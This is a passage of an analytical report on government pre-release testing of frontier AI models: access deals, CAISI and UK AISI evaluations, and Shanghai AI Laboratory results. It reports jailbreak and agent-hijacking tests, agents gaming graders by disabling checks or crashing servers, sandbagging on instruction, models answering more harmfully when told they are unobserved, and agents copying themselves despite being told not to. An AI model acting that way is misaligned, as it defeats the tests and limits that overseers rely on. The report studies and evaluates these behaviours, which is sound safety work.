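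The announcement says developers "frequently" supply such versions but mentions no duty to do so. It also gives no minimum testing period and does not specify which models a company must offer or whether the centre may publish its findings. NIST describes the results as driving "voluntary product improvements", so a developer apparently does not have to change anything after a bad result.

By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. This is the best public evidence that any government tester has had access to models before release. The announcement does not give the number of pre-release tests, which could be anywhere from a handful to nearly all of them.

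The Commerce Department took its announcement of the three new agreements offline within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found on 11 May that the link led to an error message, and later to the centre's website. The department gave no reason. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* predicted that observers would see the removal as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Several federal officials had questioned early access because it could make the government a target for foreign spies. The removal does not show that the agreements ended, and two people familiar with the centre's work told Transformer in mid-2026 that it was still testing frontier models.

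Five developers have publicly agreed to tests by the centre. Meta was not part of the May announcement, and neither Nvidia nor Amazon is among the five. Meta and Nvidia did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary document on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A company could improve all three without giving the centre a model to test.

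### What system cards reveal about government testing

System cards are one of the few places where outsiders can learn what government testers did with their access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had worked with the US and British institutes, and cited its o3 system card as a place where it had reported outside findings.

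A year later, Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered and none from the US centre. Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names no government tester in its general account of external testing. Its section on attempts to break Fable's safeguards names three private firms: Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on the task and sent more than 6,500 requests. The firms tested the version for general use, so their results mainly show how well the safeguards hold, not what the model could do without them.

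The missing credits do not prove that the US centre lacked access. When Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale after a dispute with the government, it wrote that the centre's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The centre had therefore done substantial work, but the public had only Anthropic's account of its verdict. Some findings may also be classified.

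Developers also have a say in which evaluation results are published. A Future of Life Institute survey (2025) reported that OpenAI and an evaluator may agree on excerpts from the evaluator's report, but OpenAI has the final say over what goes into the system card. A government tester that wants outsiders to see a result unwelcome to the developer needs the right to publish it elsewhere.

Transformer's comparison is still some evidence, because UK AISI's findings appeared in the cards despite facing the same commercial editing. The most likely explanations are that the British institute, which has more than three times the staff, found more, or that the US centre passed on its findings privately.

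### A model the British institute did not get

In September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times's report that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* adds that similar American organisations did get access, and that British officials worried that American developers were becoming protectionist.

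The institute had lost a great deal of access. A year earlier, Anthropic had described giving government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations that it never released, and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The researchers also worked with early safeguards and filter data, and their findings led Anthropic to change its defences.

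Anthropic did not explain the decision. One possible reason is the 19 unauthorised actions that UK AISI disclosed in August. Seventeen involved Mythos 5, and Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations afterwards. Another is Washington's restrictions on foreign access, but Ticong points out that the British could still test Mythos 5 when it was also limited to selected American organisations after a government review.

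Governments have reason to limit who holds a model this good at hacking, since each extra holder is another place it could leak from. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued in July that cutting off foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence on shared dangers without making the United States better prepared. Such a cut-off could directly hurt the United States because the American and British institutes have agreed to share research and testing, and the British one is much larger.

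The US centre's access is just as voluntary, although American developers have stronger reasons to please their own government.

### How early do testers get in?

Public records of testing periods are patchy. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the periods that developers and evaluators had disclosed. Outside experts began looking for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4o in early March 2024, and OpenAI launched the model on 13 May. Such figures can make testing look more thorough than it was. A tester who receives a model a week before launch may have less than a week to test it, because the developer needs the results in time to act on them. The developer may also keep training the model, so the released version can differ from the one the testers saw.

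The Future of Life Institute's later survey includes a case in which outside safety tests finished only after the developer was already using the model widely in-house. That is early enough to prevent misuse by customers, but late for preventing a loss of control inside the company. None of the announced agreements is known to require a test before internal use begins.

### Do Chinese testers see models before release?

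Public-facing services in China must complete a filing before launch, which gives regulators some view of them. The process focuses on content, and a company can pass it without giving specialists a version of the model with its safeguards removed.

CAICT's best-documented tests don't show that it gets early access. In July 2025 it released results for 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu (now Z.ai), according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. These three developers are known for open-weight models, so CAICT could have run many of the tests without their help. But they may have helped, since CAICT recruits companies through the industry alliance it convenes.

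Shanghai AI Laboratory can test its own models at any stage, while the US centre would have to negotiate such access. The laboratory needs other developers' cooperation to test their unreleased models, and the most capable systems from Alibaba or DeepSeek matter more than its own for assessing national risk.

In the United States, both testers and developers have publicly described early access to models for tests of dangerous capabilities. There is no comparable public description from China. Early access could still exist there in secret, particularly for the Ministry of State Security, and companies might informally let CAICT or the laboratory test an unreleased model without disclosing it.

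### What Chinese companies have promised

According to AI Frontiers, the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 closely mirror the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from that year's AI summit in Seoul. Developers who signed the Seoul commitments promised to assess severe risks before deployment, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and publish how they would stay within those thresholds. They could decide for themselves how far to involve outside evaluators or governments.

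The version that CnAISDA reissued in July 2025 gave slightly more weight to international cooperation and frontier risks. By that summer, none of the Chinese signatories to the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

Promises like these could lead to better testing inside companies, but they give state testers no right to an unreleased model. Companies' motivation to test is also weak. At the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, Graylin and colleagues heard that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, so they may do little testing that the rules don't require. Several people there said American chip restrictions had left laboratories with less computing power for tests. That is a plausible reason for running fewer agent tasks that need a lot of computing power, but it doesn't explain why a company would withhold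 results it already had.

### The SemiAnalysis count

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of how often Chinese developers disclose safety results. It covered 857 models that nine companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, gives the main figures:

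| Public disclosure | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result matched to the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases presumably had some safety disclosure that the researchers could not match to a result for that model. Of the 31 matched results, 22 appeared only after launch, when users were already relying on the model and, if it was open-weight, copying it.

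The count covers only what companies published, so it cannot show how much testing takes place in China. A company that tested all its models thoroughly but kept the results private would look the same as one that tested nothing. So would a company that had given CAICT early access under a confidentiality agreement.

The share of dangerous models without a result could also be higher or lower than the headline figure. The count starts in 2021, so it includes many models too weak to raise catastrophic risks, for which a missing report matters little. But a published safety result may cover offensive content and not weapons or hacking. Even so, nine results by launch day is very few for companies that include several of the world's leading open-weight developers.

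### What open weights give testers

Once a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, the US centre, UK AISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory can all test the same files. The US centre, for example, needed no agreement with Z.ai to assess GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities. Testers can remove the model's safeguards, read everything it writes while reasoning, and run it on machines that the developer cannot monitor. They can also test it again years later, whereas a developer may end all access to a closed model by retiring it.

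Open weights do not include the developer's internal documents or training data, which could show whether a model was trained on the test questions. The testers also have to do work that a cooperative developer would do for them, such as removing refusals without damaging the model's abilities. The largest models need a lot of computing power to run.

These tests come after release, so testers who find that a model can help build a pathogen can do little more than warn laboratories and DNA suppliers. Hall argues in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the growing use of these models exposes the limits of safeguards that only developers control.

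Chinese testers have no such access to the strongest closed American models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights secret and do not offer their services in China. Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk analyses have included foreign models, so Chinese researchers can reach some of them, presumably by downloading the open ones and using public interfaces for the rest. Through those interfaces, they would face the same filters as any customer. They cannot reach the least restricted versions, since Anthropic limits Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations.

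American law discourages special arrangements. In March 2025 the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a CnAISDA member, on its Entity List, which bars American companies from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing still allows some contact, but AI Frontiers expects its unclear limits to deter people from it.

This difference in access can distort comparisons between the two countries' models. Suppose a Chinese laboratory tests an American model through a filtered interface, and a Chinese model from downloaded weights with its refusals removed. If the American model scores lower on a weapons test, the filters may be the reason. The comparison would still be useful for judging what an ordinary customer could get, but it would understate what the American model can do for its developer or for anyone who stole its weights.

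American testers might also lose access to Chinese models. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* cites a July 2026 Reuters report that China was considering restrictions on models with advanced capabilities, possibly including fewer open-weight releases. Withholding the weights would make dangerous models harder to misuse, but it would also leave American testers with a public interface at best.

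Chinese testers would then need developers' cooperation or an order from the state. In one scenario in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a powerful Chinese model goes first to ministries, then to trusted companies, and only later, in limited form, to the public. That would give the Chinese state earlier access than it is known to have now. But the ministries might use the model themselves and never pass it to CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory for testing.

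## What has the US centre found and published?

The US centre can test many American models before release, but the five model evaluations it has published since 2025 are all about Chinese models. American models appear in them only as comparisons. Hacking is the only catastrophic capability the reports measure directly. Their published results include no test of whether a model can help make a biological or chemical weapon, or might act outside human control.

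| Published | Chinese models | Hacking ability | Safeguards and security | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Yes | Yes | General ability, cost, political content, adoption |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes | No | General ability, political content, adoption |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | No | General ability, cost |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Yes | Yes | General ability |
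| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Yes | Briefly | None |

The centre's last reports devoted to American models date from late 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. They describe pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which the institute ran jointly with UK AISI. NIST's list of the centre's publications up to June 2026 shows no later report of that kind.

### DeepSeek, September 2025

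The AI action plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first of them. CAISI used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. It ran copies of DeepSeek's weights itself rather than use the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

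The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI reprinted hacking scores in December. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 solved 73.5% and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40%. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws, Opus 4 scored 66.7% and V3.1 scored 36.7%.

CAISI also tested how easily outsiders could misuse or subvert the models. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing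 emails and stole passwords.

The hijacking result matters to a company choosing a model for its own agents, but provides little evidence about mass harm. The jailbreak result is more relevant to mass harm, though it matters less for an open-weight model, because a determined attacker can train the refusals away.

The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, and that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

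### Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation five weeks later. CAISI used eight benchmarks in four fields (hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics) and compared Kimi with GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss and the earlier DeepSeek models.

CAISI judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Kimi matched V3.1's 40% on Cybench but scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. That score was almost 14 points higher than V3.1's, arguably more than a modest improvement, but about 15 points below those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.

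In the evaluation, Kimi also agreed with party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. Kimi had few users at first, with a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had in its own.

### How CAISI estimated an eight-month gap

In its best-known finding, from a May 2026 evaluation, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results showed the model level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

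CAISI adapted item response theory, a method for grading school exams. The method gives each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimated the scores by finding those that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

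CAISI then puts the ability scores on a scale like chess ratings, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460 points between V4 and GPT-5.5 multiply the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. Opus 4.6 should succeed on the same task about 76% of the time.

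CAISI converts points into months by plotting the best American models' scores against their release dates and fitting a line through them. V4's score matched the American level of about eight months earlier, when OpenAI released GPT-5.

Sampling error has little effect on this estimate. The 95% interval on V4's score is ±28 points, or about half a month of progress if the American frontier rose by roughly 460 points in eight months.

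The choice of benchmarks matters far more. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on three of CAISI's nine tests:

- CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hard hacking puzzles (32% against 46%)
- PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language (44% against 60%)
- ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning (46% against 63%)

V4 was ahead on four of the other six tests and no more than five points behind on the remaining two. A benchmark suite without those three tests would have supported DeepSeek's claim.

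CAISI has a good reason for including them. PortBench is secret, as are most of ARC-AGI-2's questions, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training. CAISI also committed to its list of tests before seeing the results. But using a single ability score means assuming that models differ only in overall ability. If Chinese models are level with American ones in mathematics and well behind in hacking, the eight-month figure averages two quite different gaps, and the gap in hacking is the one that matters for catastrophic risk. For V4 that gap is also less certain, because CAISI ran only some of the 285 hacking puzzles and estimated the full score from those.

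### GLM-5.2 and a narrower gap

CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) calls GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. The report puts the model level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and with Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. This implies that GLM-5.2 trailed these US models by about six months overall and four months in hacking.

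Part of the gap's apparent narrowing since May may come from changes in the tests. The new report dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's weak points, and added ExploitBench, a test of hacking. GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within about two points of each other on all seven benchmarks outside hacking. Such a small improvement would be unlikely to move the American equivalent from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, which is four months newer.

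The hacking scores are more informative than the gap in months, and they include results for American models:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not tested | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and scores how powerful an attack the model can build from each. Mythos Preview, an early version of the Anthropic model that alarmed officials in spring 2026, was far ahead on this test. On the puzzles it scored slightly below GPT-5.5, a difference that could be chance, so a government that relied on puzzles alone would have missed its lead in building attacks.

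CAISI tested these American models with their outer filters off but their trained refusals in place. It also limited how much text each model could process on the puzzles. The refusals and the limit could both lead CAISI to underestimate a model, and an attacker with more money could allow the model more attempts.

The report's tests of safeguards gave mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which don't mention a criminal purpose. None of 31 publicly known agent hijacking attacks worked on it. CAISI then used software that keeps adapting its attacks to the model, as it had recommended after earlier hijacking experiments. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed models.

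GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. This test is the closest any of the five reports comes to biological weapons. The test records whether a model answers and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answers are correct. A model that gave wrong instructions would look more dangerous than one that refused, so the test measures how acceptable a model's behaviour is more than how capable the model is.

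### Kimi K3, tested with Britain

The joint assessment with UK AISI came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and four days before the company's deadline for releasing the model's weights. It was therefore one of the few government reports to appear before anyone could download the model, but it left defenders little time to prepare.

NIST reports that K3 did not build an attack that gave full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20. The institutes also tested K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

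K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences for the model, so the result doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-run company. Ten attempts are also too few to give a precise rate, since one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

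The assessment also shows how much scores can depend on the set-up. It puts GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, while the earlier report put it at 21.4% with a standard error of 0.9 points. The difference is larger than the standard error would suggest, but it doesn't change the ranking.

### Do the comparisons serve industrial policy?

When CAISI published its first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. His department exists to promote American business, and several of CAISI's findings, such as those on cost and downloads, have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Outsiders cannot check the results of secret tests such as PortBench.

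But the later reports include findings that do not help American companies. In May CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that met CAISI's conditions on ability and price. As CAISI disclosed, the comparison counted only tasks that both models solved, so it excluded money spent on failures. In July CAISI reported GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking as a strength.

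The testers also took steps to treat the Chinese models fairly. They used the settings that the developers recommended and checked that they could reproduce some of the developers' own scores. For mathematics, they used a prompt from Z.ai without which the scores would have been 5–10% lower. These steps suggest that the testers were not trying to make GLM-5.2 look weak.

British results give some independent support to the American findings on hacking. UK AISI used its own tasks and simulated networks to compare GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 with closed models. It concluded that the gap had narrowed during 2026, according to the newsletter *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). That agrees with the direction of the American figures, though not necessarily with the number of months.

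The evidence suggests that policy influences which models the centre writes about, and how ministers present the results, more than it influences the scores. The choice of subject still matters. The centre's reports state that the strongest American models are better at hacking than the Chinese ones, but the centre uses this to show how far the Chinese models lag, not to assess the danger from the American ones.

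### Agents that cheat on tests

The centre's work on methods applies to models from any country. In November 2025 Hamin and Edelman wrote for the centre, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, that they had used an AI tool to search records of its past tests for cheating. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. The two kinds they found were getting hold of the answer, for example by finding a published solution online, and fooling the automatic grader, for example by disabling the checks that the model's code was supposed to pass.

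Models solved tasks by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, and in a similar share on a software engineering benchmark. On the centre's version of CVE-Bench, the share was at least 4.8%, because models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Crashing a server is also an attack, but it takes less skill, and the grader gave it full credit.

On a benchmark where the models in the Kimi K2 comparison scored between 27% and 67%, an error of almost five points could change the order of two models with similar scores. The error may also favour stronger models. NIST's background chapter cites an experiment by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more. The GLM-5.2 report still used older CVE-Bench results to fit its trend line for hacking, and it describes no correction for cheating.

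Hamin and Edelman recommend reading the records of test runs, closing loopholes and stating clearly what an agent may do. Their study comes closer to the subject of loss of control than anything else the centre has published, because it documents agents reaching a goal in ways their testers did not intend. They did not try to establish whether the models understood that they were breaking the rules, because they were studying whether the scores were valid, and a shortcut makes a score invalid whether or not it is deliberate.

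The centre has published other methods papers. One, NIST AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results.

### DualChem

The centre's mandate includes chemical weapons, but its published model evaluations do not cover them. DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale AI released on 28 October 2026, begins to fill that gap. According to FedScoop, Scale built it with the centre under a research agreement from February 2025, and the government chose the subject.

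DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as designing and making molecules. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier chemistry benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, but these questions could come from an honest chemist or someone planning an attack. Scale AI keeps the questions private.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern.

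No novices took part in the benchmark, so it does not directly measure how much help a novice could get, although Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, describes it as a study of that question. A model might answer two-thirds of the questions correctly and still fail to help a novice, who could not tell which third was wrong. To judge the danger, the government would also need baselines from trained chemists and from novices with only a search engine.

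### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented Executive Order 14409 and its classified cyber tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story and names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. The officials were reportedly worried that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue to test models and share the results inside the government.

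The White House did not publicly confirm the instruction. A spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The instruction's wording is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covered every model or allowed exceptions.

Senator Budd objected in his June letter to Cairncross and Kratsios. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. He argued that open findings help other researchers and model developers, and praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones. Both evaluations he cited were of DeepSeek models. He defended publication partly because it helps businesses avoid Chinese products, and did not ask specifically for results on American models.

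Three weeks after the letter, CAISI published again, releasing on 17 July a GLM-5.2 assessment it had completed on 8 July (CAISI, 2026). The report includes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it that day. The Kimi K3 assessment followed within a week.

ABC News nevertheless carried an Associated Press report on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun asking why. Taken literally, the claim that publication had stopped is wrong, given the two July assessments. But it fits the months that followed, since no assessment of a newer model is known to have appeared between late July and early December. In November the centre's NIST page still presented the GLM-5.2 report as news. DualChem came out in October, but Scale published it. The NIST draft on uplift studies, dated 24 November, explains how to run a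 test but does not assess any model.

The simplest explanation is that the June instruction was meant for reports on American models, or that officials allowed exceptions for Chinese ones. The action plan had specifically called for CAISI to publish on Chinese models, and both July reports were about Chinese models. Concern about misuse explains the pattern less well, because an attacker gains little from learning that a closed model is good at hacking if Anthropic will not sell it to him. But the GLM-5.2 report identified the best hacking model that anyone could download, and said that the model had not refused to help build attacks.

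This explanation does not account for the period after July, when the centre published nothing on Chinese models either. Officials may have tightened the pause, or the centre may have had too few staff. It had only about 30 before it lost its director and other employees.

### What is public about American models

CAISI was already publishing very little about American models before the June order, so the order changed less than the headlines suggested. Of the more than 40 evaluations CAISI had completed by early May 2026, only five had led to published reports: the two from 2024, and one each on the first DeepSeek models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4. Some of the others may have been minor or classified.

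For American models newer than o1, the centre's public results are the comparison scores in its reports on Chinese models. These scores show how well GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview hack with their filters off, useful information that is hard to find elsewhere. The GLM-5.2 report also compares how often American models answer sensitive biological questions. Neither this report nor any other the centre has published since 2024 shows whether those models could help someone make a weapon.

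## What has Shanghai AI Laboratory found and published?

Shanghai AI Laboratory has published two rounds of tests for catastrophic risks, in July 2025 and February 2026. They cover 31 models, 14 of them American, and more kinds of risk than the US centre's public reports do. But the laboratory tested models under weak conditions, chose some of its warning thresholds after seeing the results, and has published no new biology or chemistry results in this series since July 2025.

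### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

The laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It sorts models into three zones separated by two lines. The red line marks an intolerable outcome, such as a model becoming able to cause real-world destruction through cyberattacks. The yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching such an outcome.

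- Green zone: the developer can release the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- Yellow zone: the developer should strengthen safeguards and control the release.
- Red zone: the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

Testers decide where to draw the lines by considering the setting in which someone would use the model, the source of the threat, and the ability that would make the harm possible. In biology, for example, the setting ranges from a novice at home to an organisation with hundreds of researchers. The threat might be that known pathogens become easier to obtain, and the ability might be fixing failed experiments.

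Western developers have written similar documents about their own models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these documents differ from one another in how they define risk levels and thresholds, so there is no settled standard for the Shanghai framework to depart from.

### One model's biology score

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, applied the framework to 18 models. One was DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open-weight Chinese model. To measure what it knew about biological hazards and whether it would share that knowledge, they used four public question sets:

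- On 1,273 multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological weapons, it got 86.3% right.
- On 510 questions about whether a protein is toxic, it got 88.4% right.
- It refused 84.5% of 297 openly dangerous requests.
- It refused 50.4% of 600 dangerous requests with subtler wording.

The safety score is the average of the two error rates and the two refusal rates, so R1 scored (13.7 + 11.6 + 84.5 + 50.4) ÷ 4, or about 40%. The yellow line is at 55%, roughly what a model would score if it matched human experts on the first set (60.5% correct), got 80% of the toxicity questions right, and refused 80% of each kind of request. R1 fell below the line, which put it in the yellow zone.

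By the same calculation, only two of the 18 models passed the threshold. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 56%, and Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B scored about 64% because it had less knowledge than most of the others and refused more often.

The score mixes ability with willingness. A model would score 50% if it knew every answer and refused every dangerous request, or if it knew nothing and refused nothing. The first model would be far more dangerous if someone removed its refusals. Anyone can remove R1's refusals, which would lower its score to about 6%.

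### What the 2025 tests found

The table summarises the seven risk areas in the 2025 report, with biology and chemistry on separate rows.

| Area | Main tests | Yellow line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 40 puzzles; 15 simulated attacks | 40% of puzzles; 50% of attack points | Best models: 25% and 41.7% |
| Biology | Public question sets | Scores based partly on human experts | Most models past the line on hazardous knowledge |
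| Chemistry | Public question sets | Score based partly on human experts | Most models past the line |
| Persuasion | Conversations with 8,913 people | 60% of conversations succeed | Best model: 63.1% |
| Deception | Pressure to lie; instructions to underperform | Safety score of 0.4 | Nearly all models on the safe side |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Behaviour when told that nobody is watching | 20-point rise in harmful answers | DeepSeek-R1 past the line in one of two experiments |
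| Self-replication | Ten trials on a computer cluster | Safety score of 0.4 | Several Qwen models past the line |
| Collusion | Simulated fraud on a social network | None | No zone assigned |

R1 solved 10 of the 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench, a public set that the US centre also uses. OpenAI's o4-mini and two Claude models each solved nine. In the simulated attacks, based mostly on real software flaws, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. No model completed the only attack that required breaking into one network and then moving into another, and none got past a properly configured firewall.

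**Biology and chemistry.** Chen and colleagues also tested whether models could find errors planted in laboratory instructions. o4-mini found 45.1% of them, and human experts found 38.4%. In chemistry, most models had extensive knowledge and rarely refused requests. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B refused 1.3% of 454 openly dangerous requests.

**Persuasion.** Each participant rated their agreement with three statements on subjects such as nuclear energy or gene editing, then talked to a model that argued for the opposite view. Participants moved toward Claude Sonnet 4's view in 63% of conversations and away from it in about 15%. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the figures were 41% and about 28%. The researchers describe no comparison group that had a neutral conversation, so the figures may include people who would have changed their rating anyway. For participants who started at the bottom of the scale, any change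 would count as movement toward the model's view.

They also had models argue with o4-mini in place of a person. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its rating 94% of the time, which suggests that models are poor stand-ins for people in such tests.

**Deception.** In the honesty test, a model first answers a neutral question, which establishes what it believes, and is then pressured to say something else. Claude Sonnet 4 kept to its earlier answer 94% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 only 45%. A second experiment tested for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling models to aim for a particular low score on 200 general-knowledge questions. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to its targets. This shows that it can underperform when told to, but a model that hid its ability without being told to would be much more dangerous.

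The part on **uncontrolled AI research** tests whether models behave differently when they are told nobody is watching, not whether they can do AI research. The researchers told models either that they were being observed or that they weren't, then tried to trick them into giving harmful answers. R1 gave such answers 13% of the time when told it was observed and 35% when told it wasn't. That 22-point gap put R1 past the yellow line, although according to the report's summary no model crossed it. R1 showed no such pattern when it had to judge the safety of answers.

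**Self-replication.** An agent had to keep an overloaded service running on a cluster of computers. It had a manual for operating the cluster and could start more copies of itself, but nobody told it to. Qwen-2.5-72B copied itself in all ten trials and always made more copies than it needed, 66 in total. The Claude models also copied themselves every time, but made only as many copies as the task required.

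Adding copies is a normal way to relieve an overloaded service, so these results alone reveal little about loss of control. For closed models, the "copy" is also only a program that calls the developer's servers, because the model's weights never leave the company. A follow-up experiment is more informative. The researchers told four models not to use any of the cluster's resources:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no copies.
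- o4-mini made copies in two of ten trials.
- Qwen3-32B, without its reasoning mode, made copies in nine.
- Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in all ten.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour as conservative because it never made more copies than it needed. An operator who had forbidden any copies would care more that the model disobeyed than about how many copies it made.

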